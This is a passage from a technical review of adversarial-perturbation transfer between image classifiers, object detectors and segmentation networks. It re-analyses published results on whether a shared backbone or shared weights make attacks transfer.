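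The 16.7 figure averages TI-DIM's 20-step and 100-step runs, while dispersion reduction has only 100-step runs. TI-DIM's 100-step runs alone average 14.7, so the lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.9. Wang and colleagues found uneven comparisons elsewhere in research on transfer attacks, and some methods failed to beat established baselines under equal settings.

Lu and colleagues found that, on several COCO detectors, 20 steps of dispersion reduction did more damage than 500 steps of any rival attack. This suggests that the extra steps don't fully explain dispersion reduction's advantage.

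DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-101 backbone was also easy to fool. On COCO images attacked with 20-step PGD, it scored 37.8 mIoU when the source model was VGG-16, 45.2 with ResNet-152 and 49.4 with Inception-v3. With dispersion reduction instead of PGD, the scores fell to 17.2, 22.7 and 23.2. VGG-16 was again the best source, although ResNet-152 belongs to the same family as DeepLabv3's backbone.

Lu and colleagues also tested 100 perturbed ImageNet photographs on the object detector in Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose network is not public. They treated the detector's output on the clean photographs as correct, so the score started at 100. Dispersion reduction lowered it to 32.9 when the perturbations were made on VGG-16 and to 33.3 when they were made on ResNet-152. MI-FGSM lowered it to 42.6 and 41.0. An attacker can therefore do considerable damage without knowing the detector's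 backbone, but the result leaves open whether any similarity between that backbone and the source networks helped.

### Does belonging to the same family help?

Attacks can transfer strongly without shared weights. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have different architectures, yet simple PGD on one nearly disabled three detectors built on the other.

The table also offers a weaker test of whether shared architecture matters. ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 use the same kind of building block, but they differ in depth and come from separate training runs. Under 20-step PGD, attacks made on VGG-16 were more effective than attacks made on ResNet-152 against all five ResNet-50 detectors, which suggests that sharing an architecture family doesn't matter much.

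VGG-16 might simply be the stronger source, but its lead over ResNet-152 varied between detectors and was largest on those with ResNet-family backbones. Faster R-CNN kept 1.42 times as much mAP under ResNet-152 perturbations as under VGG-16 perturbations. The ratio was 1.46 for Mask R-CNN and 1.30 for RetinaNet, but only 1.18 for both YOLOv3 and SSD.

Measured in points, the result is less clear. With VGG-16 as the other source and YOLOv3 as the other victim, the difference of differences for Faster R-CNN is

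(9.7 − 13.8) − (33.5 − 39.4) = −4.1 + 5.9 = +1.8

If SSD replaces YOLOv3 as the detector used for comparison, the effect is −1.0. Because its sign depends on both the scale and the detector used for comparison, the effect is too small to establish from this table.

When Inception-v3 is the other source, the formula's results mostly reflect Inception-v3's weakness against Faster R-CNN, which shows up whichever source it is compared with. The formula gives ResNet-152 an advantage of +5.8 points against Faster R-CNN when YOLOv3 is the other victim and +7.9 when SSD is. It gives +4.0 and +8.9 for VGG-16, which is not from the same family as Faster R-CNN's backbone.

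RetinaNet's results suggest the same thing. It also has a ResNet-50 backbone, but with Inception-v3 as the other source, its results are −2.6 and −0.5. Lu and colleagues took Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN from torchvision and RetinaNet from a separate Keras implementation, so the detectors may differ in how they resize and normalize images, or in which ImageNet weights they started from. The images made on Inception-v3 were also larger than the others, so a detector would have enlarged them by a different factor. Either difference could produce a gap of several points even if the backbone had no effect.

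The table doesn't show how much identical weights would add, because no source was a ResNet-50. Measuring that would have required one more source, the ImageNet classifier that torchvision's Faster R-CNN started from. Dispersion reduction would suit this test because the attacker chooses which layer to attack, and could target the blocks that torchvision freezes by default separately from the later ones.

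### Generators that attack middle layers

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. An attacker can instead train a generator once, a network that then perturbs any image in a single pass. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) trained generators against the middle layers of ImageNet classifiers and tested them on detectors with four different backbones.

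During training, the generator outputs an altered image, which the procedure clips to the budget to give x̂. The original x and the altered x̂ then pass through a classifier with frozen weights as far as layer ℓ. The loss is the squared distance between the two feature maps:

L = ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x̂)‖²

Training adjusts the generator's weights to maximize this distance. Dispersion reduction pushes the features toward one flat value, but this loss rewards any large change. As with dispersion reduction, middle layers worked best. Nakka and Salzmann found that the best layer did not depend on the victim in 24 of 25 cross-task tests.

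The attack method mattered a great deal even when the source and the loss stayed the same. When Nakka and Salzmann maximized the distance with ten steps of PGD, the perturbations changed the label on 41.8% of images, averaged over classifiers other than the source. With generators instead, they changed it on 86.8%. Ten steps is a short run, so the comparison probably overstates the generators' advantage, but 45 points is a large gap for two attacks that exploit the same features of the same classifiers.

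For the detection test, Nakka and Salzmann trained four SSD detectors on PASCAL VOC, each with a different backbone, and attacked them on 4,952 VOC test images at ε = 16. The table gives the detectors' mAP under attack by generators trained on ImageNet photographs.

| Source classifier | SSD with VGG-16 | SSD with ResNet-50 | SSD with EfficientNet | SSD with MobileNet-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 55.4 |
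| VGG-16 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| SqueezeNet | 13.1 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 6.2 |

The generator trained on DenseNet-121 produced the strongest attacks against all four detectors, although none of the detectors has a DenseNet backbone. It lowered the mAP of the detector built on VGG-16 to 4.7, while a generator trained on VGG-16, the matching backbone, lowered it only to 8.3.

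Success against classifiers also did not predict success against detectors. The Inception-v3 generator fooled other classifiers on 94.1% of images, close to the DenseNet-121 generator's 94.9%, but it was the weakest of the five generators against every SSD.

### A matched pair in the SSD table

Unlike the COCO experiments, the SSD table includes a source classifier with the same architecture as one victim's backbone, VGG-16. It also includes a source from the same family as a victim's backbone, ResNet-152 with ResNet-50. For each pair, there are eight ways to compute the difference of differences, because the second source can be any of the other four classifiers and the second victim can be either the EfficientNet or the MobileNet detector.

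The averages of the eight appear below, with the same averages for GAP and CDA, two older generator attacks that Nakka and Salzmann tested. Both train the generator on the classifier's final output instead of a middle layer. Positive numbers show how many more points of mAP the matching source removed than expected from its general strength.

| Attack | VGG-16 against SSD with VGG-16 | ResNet-152 against SSD with ResNet-50 |
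|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer generator | +5.0 | +0.3 |
| GAP | −0.7 | +3.7 |
| CDA | +1.0 | −1.3 |

The first row is consistent with inherited weights mattering and membership in the same architecture family not mattering, because two VGG-16 networks can share weights, while ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 have separate ones. The pattern held when Nakka and Salzmann trained the generators on comic-book images or paintings instead of photographs. The VGG-16 pair still gained 4.8 and 4.6 points, and the ResNet pair gained 0.7 and 0.0.

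The pattern reverses under GAP, where the VGG-16 pair gained nothing and the looser ResNet match gained almost four points. If inherited weights mattered, their effect might be stronger under one attack than another, but it should not favor the pair that shares no weights. Because the table has only one exact match, the five points could also come from some other trait of VGG-16, such as its lack of the shortcut connections that ResNets have.

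The six matched attacks lowered mAP by 52 to 60 points, so even the largest of these effects, a bonus of five points, would be less than a tenth of the drop. That comparison may understate the bonus, because several scores are already close to zero and a matching source could not lower them much further. Nakka and Salzmann also counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, which removes uncertain but correct boxes and pushes mAP closer to zero.

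Nakka and Salzmann report the SSD training schedule, including 120,000 iterations and an initial learning rate of 0.001, but they do not say whether the backbones started from ImageNet weights. This makes the VGG-16 result less informative, because if that backbone started from random weights, the five points could reflect only the architecture.

### What unrelated backbones have in common

Nakka and Salzmann attribute the transfer to similar features in the middle layers of different networks. They measured this similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1 that is high when two layers treat the same pairs of images as alike. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the attacked layers of VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.75, and those of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.76. Layers at very different depths were much less similar, with an early layer of VGG-16 and the last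 block of DenseNet-121 scoring 0.14.

These numbers support the hypothesis behind dispersion reduction, that separately trained networks learn similar features. They fit less well with the idea that middle layers are more alike across networks than other layers are. The last blocks of VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 scored only 0.45, but those of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.74, about as high as their middle layers.

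All three networks also learned from ImageNet, so the similarity could come from either the shared data or a general tendency of vision networks. Nakka and Salzmann tried to remove the shared data by training generators against ChestXNet, a classifier for chest X-rays. At ε = 10, these generators still fooled ImageNet classifiers on 68.5% of images on average, compared with 86.8% for generators trained against ImageNet classifiers. When the generator's training images were also X-rays, the rate was 60.4%. These tests did not include detectors. Nakka and Salzmann don't say whether ChestXNet started from ImageNet weights. If it did, the tests did not fully remove ImageNet's influence.

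### A newer generator and the family effect among classifiers

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual source classifier with two vision transformers trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. DINO was trained to give different views of the same picture similar features, and MAE was trained to fill in hidden patches. The generator, dSVA, is trained to disturb the internal features of both at once.

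Wu and colleagues tested dSVA on twelve classifiers, and their results show a much larger family effect than any in the SSD table. Against ResNet-50, dSVA succeeded on 81.7% of images, while BIA, an older generator trained on ResNet-152, succeeded on 92.5%. Against EfficientNet, which matched none of the sources, dSVA had the highest success rate at 95.3%, and the best generator trained on a convolutional network reached 91.0%.

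Their results for CDA allow a closer comparison, because Nakka and Salzmann tested CDA on detectors. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, CDA fooled the classifier VGG-16 on 99.3% of images from VGG-19 and 93.0% from ResNet-152. It fooled ResNet-50 on 69.2% from VGG-19 and 88.9% from ResNet-152. Both diagonal pairs belong to the same family, so the difference of differences has to be halved:

[(99.3 − 93.0) − (69.2 − 88.9)] / 2 = 13.0 percentage points

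The same crossed calculation for CDA on the SSD detectors, with VGG-16 in place of VGG-19, gives 0.9 points of mAP. The two results use different scores and different budgets (ε = 10 for the classifiers and 16 for the detectors), so their ratio means little. Still, under the same attack, the advantage is clear among classifiers but nearly disappears among detectors. Fine-tuning may have removed it, or the larger budget may have damaged the detectors so badly that the choice of source hardly mattered.

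## Perturbations exchanged between detectors and segmentation networks

These experiments use a detector or a segmentation network as the source model instead of an ImageNet classifier, but they still test whether sharing a backbone helps a perturbation transfer from one task to another. Both the source and the victim have been fine-tuned, so even if they started from the same ImageNet weights, those weights have since changed separately in each model.

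### Eleven models fine-tuned on driving scenes

The largest set of results comes from *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, in which Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compared six detectors with five segmentation networks, which outline each object. All eleven were trained for their task on BDD100K, a dataset of 100,000 driving scenes. The detectors are Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50, ResNet-101 or Swin-T backbone and RetinaNet with a ResNet-50, ResNet-101 or PVT backbone. Swin-T and PVT are vision transformers. The segmentation networks are Mask R-CNN and GCNet, each with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and Mask2Former with Swin-T.

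Chen and colleagues perturbed the same 1,000 images against each of eleven models, using 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16, and tested all eleven on each resulting set. The detectors score about 30 mAP on clean images and the segmentation networks about 20, so the share of its clean mAP that a model keeps is easier to compare than the drop in points.

Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 lowered RetinaNet with ResNet-50 from 28.7 to 2.2 mAP (8% of its clean score) and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 from 19.8 to 1.5 (also 8%). Faster R-CNN with Swin-T fell only from 31.8 to 17.0 (53%). The table gives the share of clean mAP each detector kept, with one column per source, where "F" is Faster R-CNN and "R" is RetinaNet.

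| Victim (clean mAP) | F, ResNet-50 | F, ResNet-101 | F, Swin-T | R, ResNet-50 | R, ResNet-101 | R, PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, ResNet-50 (30.2) | 1% | 19% | 61% | 1% | 12% | 39% |
| F, ResNet-101 (30.3) | 25% | 1% | 61% | 11% | 3% | 43% |
| F, Swin-T (31.8) | 53% | 52% | 5% | 36% | 38% | 47% |
| R, ResNet-50 (28.7) | 8% | 15% | 59% | 0% | 9% | 36% |
| R, ResNet-101 (29.2) | 26% | 8% | 61% | 9% | 0% | 41% |
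| R, PVT (29.8) | 43% | 44% | 62% | 25% | 30% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer than the design of the detector around it. They point out that perturbations transfer poorly between detectors that share a design but not a backbone, such as Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and Faster R-CNN with Swin-T. This doesn't establish their conclusion, because a Swin-T detector might be harder to fool in general. It kept more of its mAP than the ResNet detectors did under perturbations from PVT, a backbone that none of these detectors uses.

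The four ResNet detectors allow a fairer test because they combine two designs with two depths. Each source detector therefore has one victim that shares only its backbone, one that shares only its design, and one that shares neither. On average, victims kept 4.9% of their clean mAP when they shared the source's backbone, 15.5% when they shared its design, and 16.0% when they shared neither. Sharing a backbone thus lowered the retained share by about 11 percentage points, compared with half a point for sharing a design. Each detector is a source once and a victim once in every average, so differences in how strong their perturbations are and how easily they are fooled largely cancel.

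The conclusion holds for these detectors, though BDD100K lists both designs with a feature pyramid, a set of layers that merges the backbone's feature maps before the head uses them.

Perturbations also transferred better between detectors and segmentation networks when their ResNet backbones had the same depth. Perturbations made on a ResNet detector left Mask R-CNN and GCNet with an average of 7.0% of their clean mAP when the depths matched and 15.2% when they did not. In the other direction, the detectors kept an average of 24.8% and 38.6%. The segmentation networks were weaker sources, perhaps because they were trained on less data. BDD100K has 7,000 training images with object outlines, compared with 70,000 with boxes.

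Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN and has a similar head, but perturbations made on it were less effective against Faster R-CNN than those made on RetinaNet. When all three detectors had ResNet-50 backbones, perturbations made on Mask R-CNN left Faster R-CNN with 29% of its clean mAP, while those made on RetinaNet left it with 1%.

Two models that fail on the same image may also make different mistakes. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 produced far more false objects, especially riders and motorcycles, in that model than in Mask R-CNN with the same backbone. Chen and colleagues use such disagreement to detect attacks. They match the boxes and outlines that agree in location and label, calculate the matched share of each model's detections, and take the harmonic mean of the two shares. For pairs with similar designs and ResNet backbones, this score fell as low as 0 under attack.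 The low scores are consistent with a perturbation corrupting features that both models use, which each head then turns into different errors, but separate weaknesses in the two models could also produce them.

### Same family or same weights?

Chen and colleagues say that all eleven models were "fine-tuned on the BDD100k dataset" but don't say which weights the training started from. The models come from BDD100K's public collection and from MMDetection, an open-source detection library. For Mask R-CNN and GCNet, BDD100K publishes outline scores of 19.88, 20.51, 20.07 and 20.77. These are all within 0.1 of the clean scores in the paper, so they almost certainly come from the same trained networks.

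The BDD100K models use MMDetection's common settings unless noted otherwise. MMDetection's *Benchmark and Model Zoo* says that PyTorch-style ImageNet backbones come from PyTorch's own collection. The example Mask R-CNN settings in MMDetection's *Tutorial 1* load torchvision's ResNet-50 weights and freeze the first of the backbone's four stages. If the BDD100K models kept these defaults, those with a ResNet-50 backbone all started from the same weights and still have identical first stages. The ResNet-101 models would also share their starting weights, but those weights would come from a different ImageNet training run.

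The substantial transfer between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 therefore can't come from inherited weights. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 lowered the ResNet-101 version from 30.3 to 7.5 mAP. The difference of differences measures how much of this transfer is specific to the ResNet family. For a Faster R-CNN victim, the sources are the three RetinaNets. The one with PVT is the source outside the family, and Faster R-CNN with Swin-T is the comparison victim. For a RetinaNet victim, the two designs switch roles. The results are in percentage points of clean mAP.

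| Victim | Gain from a ResNet of the other depth | Gain from the same ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 18 | 28 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 22 | 31 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 26 | 33 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 16 | 36 |

On average, a ResNet of mismatched depth gained 21 points, while one of matching depth gained 32. About two thirds of the apparent backbone effect therefore occurs without any shared weights. The other 11 points combine the effects of inherited weights and an exact match in depth, which can't be separated using these models.

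The 21-point gain may not be specific to ResNets. Every other backbone is a transformer, so the gain could come from convolution in general. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, ResNet sources had no clear advantage over VGG-16, another convolutional network. A VGG-16 detector trained on BDD100K would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The 11-point figure may also be an underestimate, because the best-matched attacks left little mAP to remove. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack at smaller perturbation budgets but give mAP for only one pair, a Faster R-CNN source and a Mask R-CNN victim, both built on ResNet-50. The table shows the share of clean mAP that each detector kept.

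| ε | Faster R-CNN (source) | Mask R-CNN (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 95% |
| 2 | 84% | 86% |
| 4 | 62% | 68% |
| 8 | 14% | 31% |
| 16 | 1% | 8% |

At ε = 4 the victim lost 32% of its mAP and the source lost 38%, so the perturbation harmed the victim nearly as much as the model it was computed on. This would be a good budget for measuring the backbone effect, since both models still partly work, but the measurement would also require the same numbers for a victim and a source with other backbones.

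### The Swin-T pair

Sharing a Swin-T backbone seems to help perturbations transfer much less than sharing a ResNet does. Perturbations made on Mask2Former reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with Swin-T from 31.8 to 22.4, which is 70% of its clean value. But Mask2Former's perturbations were weak against every model, and the other five detectors kept 80% to 83% of their clean mAP. Even Mask2Former itself kept 13% of its clean mAP under PGD, while every ResNet model kept less than 1% under its own attack.

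Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 can serve as the other source and RetinaNet with PVT as the other victim. In shares of clean mAP kept, the shared backbone then gains

(65.1 − 70.4) − (61.1 − 83.2) = −5.3 + 22.1 = +16.8 points

In the opposite direction, perturbations made on Faster R-CNN with Swin-T left Mask2Former with 34%, but left the four ResNet segmentation networks with 50% to 53%. With Faster R-CNN on ResNet-50 as the other source and the same PVT detector as the other victim, the gain is

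(44.8 − 33.8) − (43.0 − 61.7) = 11.0 + 18.7 = +29.7 points

With Faster R-CNN as the source, the gain is within the 28 to 36 point range for an exact ResNet match. With Mask2Former as the source, it is about half that. Weak sources therefore explain much of the low raw transfer, but perhaps not all of it. It is uncertain whether the two Swin-T models also started from the same weights, because BDD100K's collection includes the Faster R-CNN but its segmentation list has no Mask2Former.

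### Smaller perturbations in 2017

Nine years earlier, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, ran what they believed was the first systematic study of this kind of transfer. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), treats every pixel of a segmentation or every candidate box of a detector as a separate target tₙ. It gives each target a random wrong label l′ₙ in place of the correct label lₙ, then lowers

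L = Σₙ [f(x, tₙ, lₙ) − f(x, tₙ, l′ₙ)]

where f is the network's score for a label at that target. Each step uses only the targets that the network still classifies correctly and moves no pixel value by more than half a gray level. The attack stops when no such targets remain, or after 150 steps for detection and 200 for segmentation.

A detector can propose new boxes once the image has changed, and it may classify them correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore loosened the filter that removes overlapping boxes, which raised the number of candidates from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. They then attacked every candidate that overlapped a real object and received some confidence for that object's class.

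Because DAG stops so early, its perturbations are tiny, with a root-mean-square size of less than one gray level, although individual pixels can change more. The table shows the results for perturbations that Xie and colleagues made on FCN, a fully convolutional segmentation network, with a VGG-16 backbone. Scores are mIoU for FCN and DeepLab and mAP for Faster R-CNN, which was tested on a different set of images.

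| Victim | In common with the source | Clean | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, VGG-16, larger training set | backbone, design, task | 67.09 | 16.36 | 24% |
| DeepLab, VGG-16 | backbone, task | 70.72 | 45.16 | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | backbone | 68.88 | 56.33 | 82% |
| FCN, AlexNet | design, task | 48.04 | 46.21 | 96% |
| DeepLab, ResNet-101 | task | 76.11 | 73.98 | 97% |
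| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | none of these | 56.83 | 55.24 | 97% |

Perturbations barely transferred between models with different backbones, even when both were FCNs. Among models that shared a backbone, transfer increased as the models became more alike in other ways, so network design mattered here, unlike on BDD100K.

The backbone accounts for nearly all of the transfer between tasks. FCN with AlexNet can serve as the other source and Faster R-CNN with ZFNet as the other victim, which gives

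(68.62 − 56.33) − (55.61 − 55.24) = 12.29 − 0.37 = 11.9 points

out of a total drop of 12.6. In the opposite direction, perturbations made on Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 lowered FCN with VGG-16 from 54.87 to 43.06 mIoU, while those made on the ZFNet version lowered it only to 51.94.

Xie and colleagues also exchanged perturbations between detectors with the same design and backbone but different training data. One version of each Faster R-CNN was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, and the other on the 2007 and 2012 editions combined.

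| Source | ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | VGG-16, 2007 | VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 |
| ZFNet, 2007 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 |
| VGG-16, 2007 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 |
| VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 |

For the two sources that learned from 2007 alone, tested on the two detectors with more data, the difference of differences is

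[(59.31 − 22.15) + (69.47 − 48.05)] / 2 = 29.3 points

The average drop in the two matched pairs was 31.5 points, and more than nine tenths of that drop depended on the match. The larger training set contains the smaller one, which may inflate the figure. When Xie and colleagues trained ZFNet detectors on sets with no images in common, the transfer was weaker but still large, with mAP falling from 56.03 to 25.40 in one direction and from 58.70 to 30.41 in the other.

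Xie and colleagues conclude that perturbations are closely tied to a network's architecture. They suggest that networks share some basic weakness even though they start from different initial weights. But it is doubtful that the matched detectors did start from different weights. Xie and colleagues used publicly available models, and if those followed the original recipe of Ren and colleagues, both VGG-16 detectors started from ImageNet weights and kept those of the earliest layers unchanged. The 29 points could then come from the architecture, the inherited weights or both. The detectors in each pair also have the same head design, which may also contribute.

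### Why the two studies differ

On BDD100K, perturbations removed a large part of the victim's mAP even when the backbones had little in common. Faster R-CNN with Swin-T lost 47% of its mAP to an attack made on the ResNet-50 version. Under the DAG attack, however, Faster R-CNN lost only 3% to 7% when the source model had the other backbone.

The size of the perturbation is the most likely reason. DAG stops once the source network is wrong, while PGD with 40 steps at ε = 16 keeps increasing the loss long after that, so it can do more damage to features that many networks share. But size alone is not enough. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the DAG perturbations, the VGG-16 detector trained on 2007 data scored 68.68, almost its clean score of 69.14.

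Small perturbations made on different backbones also hardly interfere with each other. Adding a perturbation made on the ZFNet detector to one made on the VGG-16 detector lowered the two detectors to 3.98 and 7.00 mAP, close to the 3.61 and 5.92 mAP that each perturbation produced alone on the detector it was made on. Xie and colleagues infer that different architectures produce roughly orthogonal perturbations. An attacker who does not know the victim's backbone can therefore add several together. The sum of four perturbations, made on two detectors and two segmentation networks, lowered a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone from 80.20 to 64.52 mAP, while the best single perturbation lowered it to 73.86.

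Chow and colleagues used a perturbation budget between these two extremes, about 8 gray levels. They kept the YOLOv3 design and changed only its backbone. TOG perturbations made on the Darknet-53 version lowered the MobileNetV1 version from 71.84 to 60.13 mAP, and those made on the MobileNetV1 version lowered the Darknet-53 version from 83.43 to 74.62. The target models kept 84% and 89% of their clean scores, while the same attack left each source model with less than 1%. So the attack transferred only weakly between detectors that shared a design, but the test included no second YOLOv3 on either backbone, so it can't show how much a matching backbone would have increased the transfer.

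## Universal perturbations made from a pretrained encoder

In the experiments so far, each image had its own perturbation. An attacker can also compute a single universal perturbation in advance and add it to every image. Here the attacker computes it using an encoder, a pretrained feature extractor released without a task-specific head. The attacker downloads the encoder but doesn't know what task or data others will fine-tune it on. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), a paper on defenses, assumes the same attacker, whose perturbations are meant to still work after fine-tuning.

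Such a perturbation may still work after fine-tuning, but the inherited weights are the likely reason only if it works less well on a victim model built on a different encoder. Of the two main papers on this attack, only one reports a test on a different encoder, and only for classification.

### Raising the activations of the first layer

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, look for one perturbation δ that makes the outputs of the encoder's first layer as large as possible. Averaged over ImageNet photographs x, their attack, L4A, maximizes

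E ‖f₁(x + δ)‖², with no pixel value moving by more than 0.05

f₁ is the first layer's feature map, and the squared norm is the sum of its squared values. The budget applies to pixel values from 0 to 1 and is about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. At each step, the attacker runs 16 photographs through the first layer, computes the gradient of the sum with respect to δ, and moves δ in the direction that increases the sum. The attack doesn't need labels or a head.

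Dispersion reduction makes the values in a feature map more uniform, while L4A raises them. In Ban and Dong's example, the fine-tuned network responded to details such as tires and lamps in a clean photograph of a car. Adding the perturbation produced high activations across the whole feature map, which masked those details.

They chose the first layer because fine-tuning seemed to change it least. They compared each layer's weights before and after fine-tuning in two ResNets and a vision transformer, and the Frobenius norm of the difference (the square root of the summed squared changes) rose with depth in all three.

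This measure also rises with the number of weights in a layer. If every weight moved by 0.001, a layer with a million weights would score 1 and a layer with 10,000 would score 0.1. A ResNet's later layers are much larger than its first ones. Ban and Dong mention rescaling the results to a range from 0 to 1, but they don't mention correcting for layer size. The evidence from the vision transformer is more convincing because its blocks are all the same size.

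L4A has two extensions. One adds the second layer's activations to the objective, weighted by a factor λ. The other deals with differences in brightness and contrast between datasets by adding the term λ‖f₁(n + δ)‖², where n is an image of Gaussian noise. The noise's mean is drawn from between 0.4 and 0.6 and its standard deviation from between 0.05 and 0.1, so δ has to work over a range of image statistics.

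Varying the noise's mean and standard deviation seems to matter more than adding the noise. On a ResNet-50, the noise term raised the average success rate from 71.2% to 77.8%, but when Ban and Dong fixed the mean and standard deviation at ImageNet's values, the rate was only 69.5%.

### Error rates after fine-tuning

Ban and Dong attacked encoders pretrained with four methods: MAE (which Wu and colleagues also used), SimCLRv2, MoCo and CLIP. SimCLRv2 and MoCo, like DINO, train a network on different views of the same photograph, while CLIP trains it to match photographs with captions. They tested the attacks on classifiers fine-tuned from each encoder on ten datasets, including datasets of cars, pets, food and textures, and small general-purpose collections such as CIFAR10 and STL10.

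The table gives the average error rate over the ten datasets, in percent.

| Attack | SimCLRv2, ResNet-50 | SimCLRv2, ResNet-101 | MAE, vision transformer | MoCo, ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.6 | 12.7 | 12.3 | not given | not given |
| Dispersion reduction | 48.3 | 42.6 | 27.0 | 44.9 | 77.9 |
| Best rival attack | 69.3 | 59.3 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 89.1 |
| L4A, first layer | 71.2 | 66.9 | 94.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 |
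| L4A, first two layers | 72.6 | 71.9 | 94.4 | 54.7 | 91.4 |
| L4A, first layer and noise | 77.8 | 72.2 | 95.3 | 59.7 | 93.6 |

These perturbations still cause errors after fine-tuning. Adding 0.05 to every pixel value left the error rate between 12.5% and 13.8% for the first three encoders, so the size of the perturbations alone does not explain the errors.

L4A's lead over other attacks is less certain. The full version beats the best rival by 4.5 to 17.6 points, but the plain first-layer version loses to that rival on the MoCo and CLIP encoders. Ban and Dong ran each attack once and reported the best result from four checkpoints during its optimization. They also list the same ResNet-50 results in two places under different dataset names, so the averages are safer to use than the results for single datasets.

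The best layer to attack also differed from the one in earlier experiments. Lu and colleagues, and Nakka and Salzmann, had the most success with middle layers when the victim had an unrelated backbone. Ban and Dong divided each encoder into five blocks and found that attacking lower blocks worked better on the fine-tuned models. Adding the upper three blocks to the two-layer attack on the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50 lowered its success rate from 72.6% to 62.4% when those blocks had a weight of 100, but smaller weights lowered it by only about a percentage point.

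This result would make sense if the attack depends on weights that fine-tuning barely changes. But the early layers of separately trained networks also resemble each other, so the layer comparison doesn't show that the attack works only on models that inherited the attacked weights.

Nor does starting from the same weights guarantee that a perturbation will transfer. One of the rival attacks, the original universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), puts a linear classifier on the encoder and pushes images across its class boundaries. On the ResNet-101 encoder, UAP reached an error rate of 88.1% on ImageNet but only 43.9% on the fine-tuned models. First-layer L4A went the other way, from 37.4% to about 67%. (The fine-tuned models also have new images and new classes, so changed weights need not be the whole reason for UAP's decline.)

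Ban and Dong explain the contrast by gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients that an attack computes on different images. On ResNet-101 it was 0.61 for L4A and 0.002 for UAP. If the gradients are similar, one perturbation works on many images, including images from other datasets. This would help explain why L4A works on new data, but it explains little about the effect of changed weights. The evidence is also weak. Across the seven other attacks in the comparison, alignment correlates slightly negatively with success after fine-tuning, and the attack with the lowest alignment, a momentum version of UAP, had the second-highest success.

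Two further tests suggest that transfer doesn't always fade as the weights move away from the encoder's. In the first, Ban and Dong followed a model during fine-tuning on STL10 and found that it became easier to fool. Its accuracy under attack fell from 55.0% after five epochs to 29.0% after 19, when training had converged, while its clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

The second test used adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model on perturbed images. The method they used also has a term meant to preserve the encoder's useful features. Against the ResNet-50 models, the average error rate under two-layer L4A fell from 72.6% to 30.8%. On DTD, the dataset of textures, the error rate was still 50.7%, but the best rival attack reached 48.5% and the weakest 37.2%. Ban and Dong don't report clean accuracy for these models, and many of the errors on DTD are probably ones that the model would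 have made without an attack. (Standard fine-tuning already left a clean error of 29.4% on that dataset.)

### Weaker effects on detection and segmentation

Ban and Dong also tested a COCO detector from MMDetection whose ResNet-50 backbone was initialized from MoCo v2, an encoder trained without labels on ImageNet photographs. L4A with noise lowered the detector's mAP to 26.5, the two-layer version to 29.3 and the first-layer version to 29.8. Under the competing attacks, mAP ranged from 29.8 to 34.2.

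The paper does not give the detector's score on unperturbed images or name the exact model. OpenMMLab, which maintains MMDetection, lists 38.0 mAP for a Mask R-CNN with a MoCo v2 ResNet-50, and its settings freeze none of the backbone's four stages. MMSelfSup, a related library, lists 40.2 for a similar model. If the attacked detector was similar to these, the strongest perturbation removed about 12 to 14 points, or roughly a third of the score.

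The segmentation test used a vision transformer pretrained with MAE and fine-tuned on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes. The three versions of L4A lowered its score to between 39.4 and 39.6 mIoU, and the best rival attack lowered it to 40.6. OpenMMLab lists a clean score of 48.1 for a model of this type, so L4A probably removed about 9 points and left more than 80% of the score. The same kind of encoder had an error rate of about 95% under attack in the classification tests.

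Using one perturbation for all images seems to weaken the attack more than knowing the encoder strengthens it. The per-image perturbations that Lu and colleagues made on the unrelated VGG-16 left a Faster R-CNN at 4.9 mAP. Their budget was 16 instead of 13, and their images were smaller, but neither difference seems likely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. The size of the universal perturbation's pattern may also have contributed to the gap. Ban and Dong computed the pattern at 224 × 224 pixels and do not say how they fitted it to the larger COCO images.

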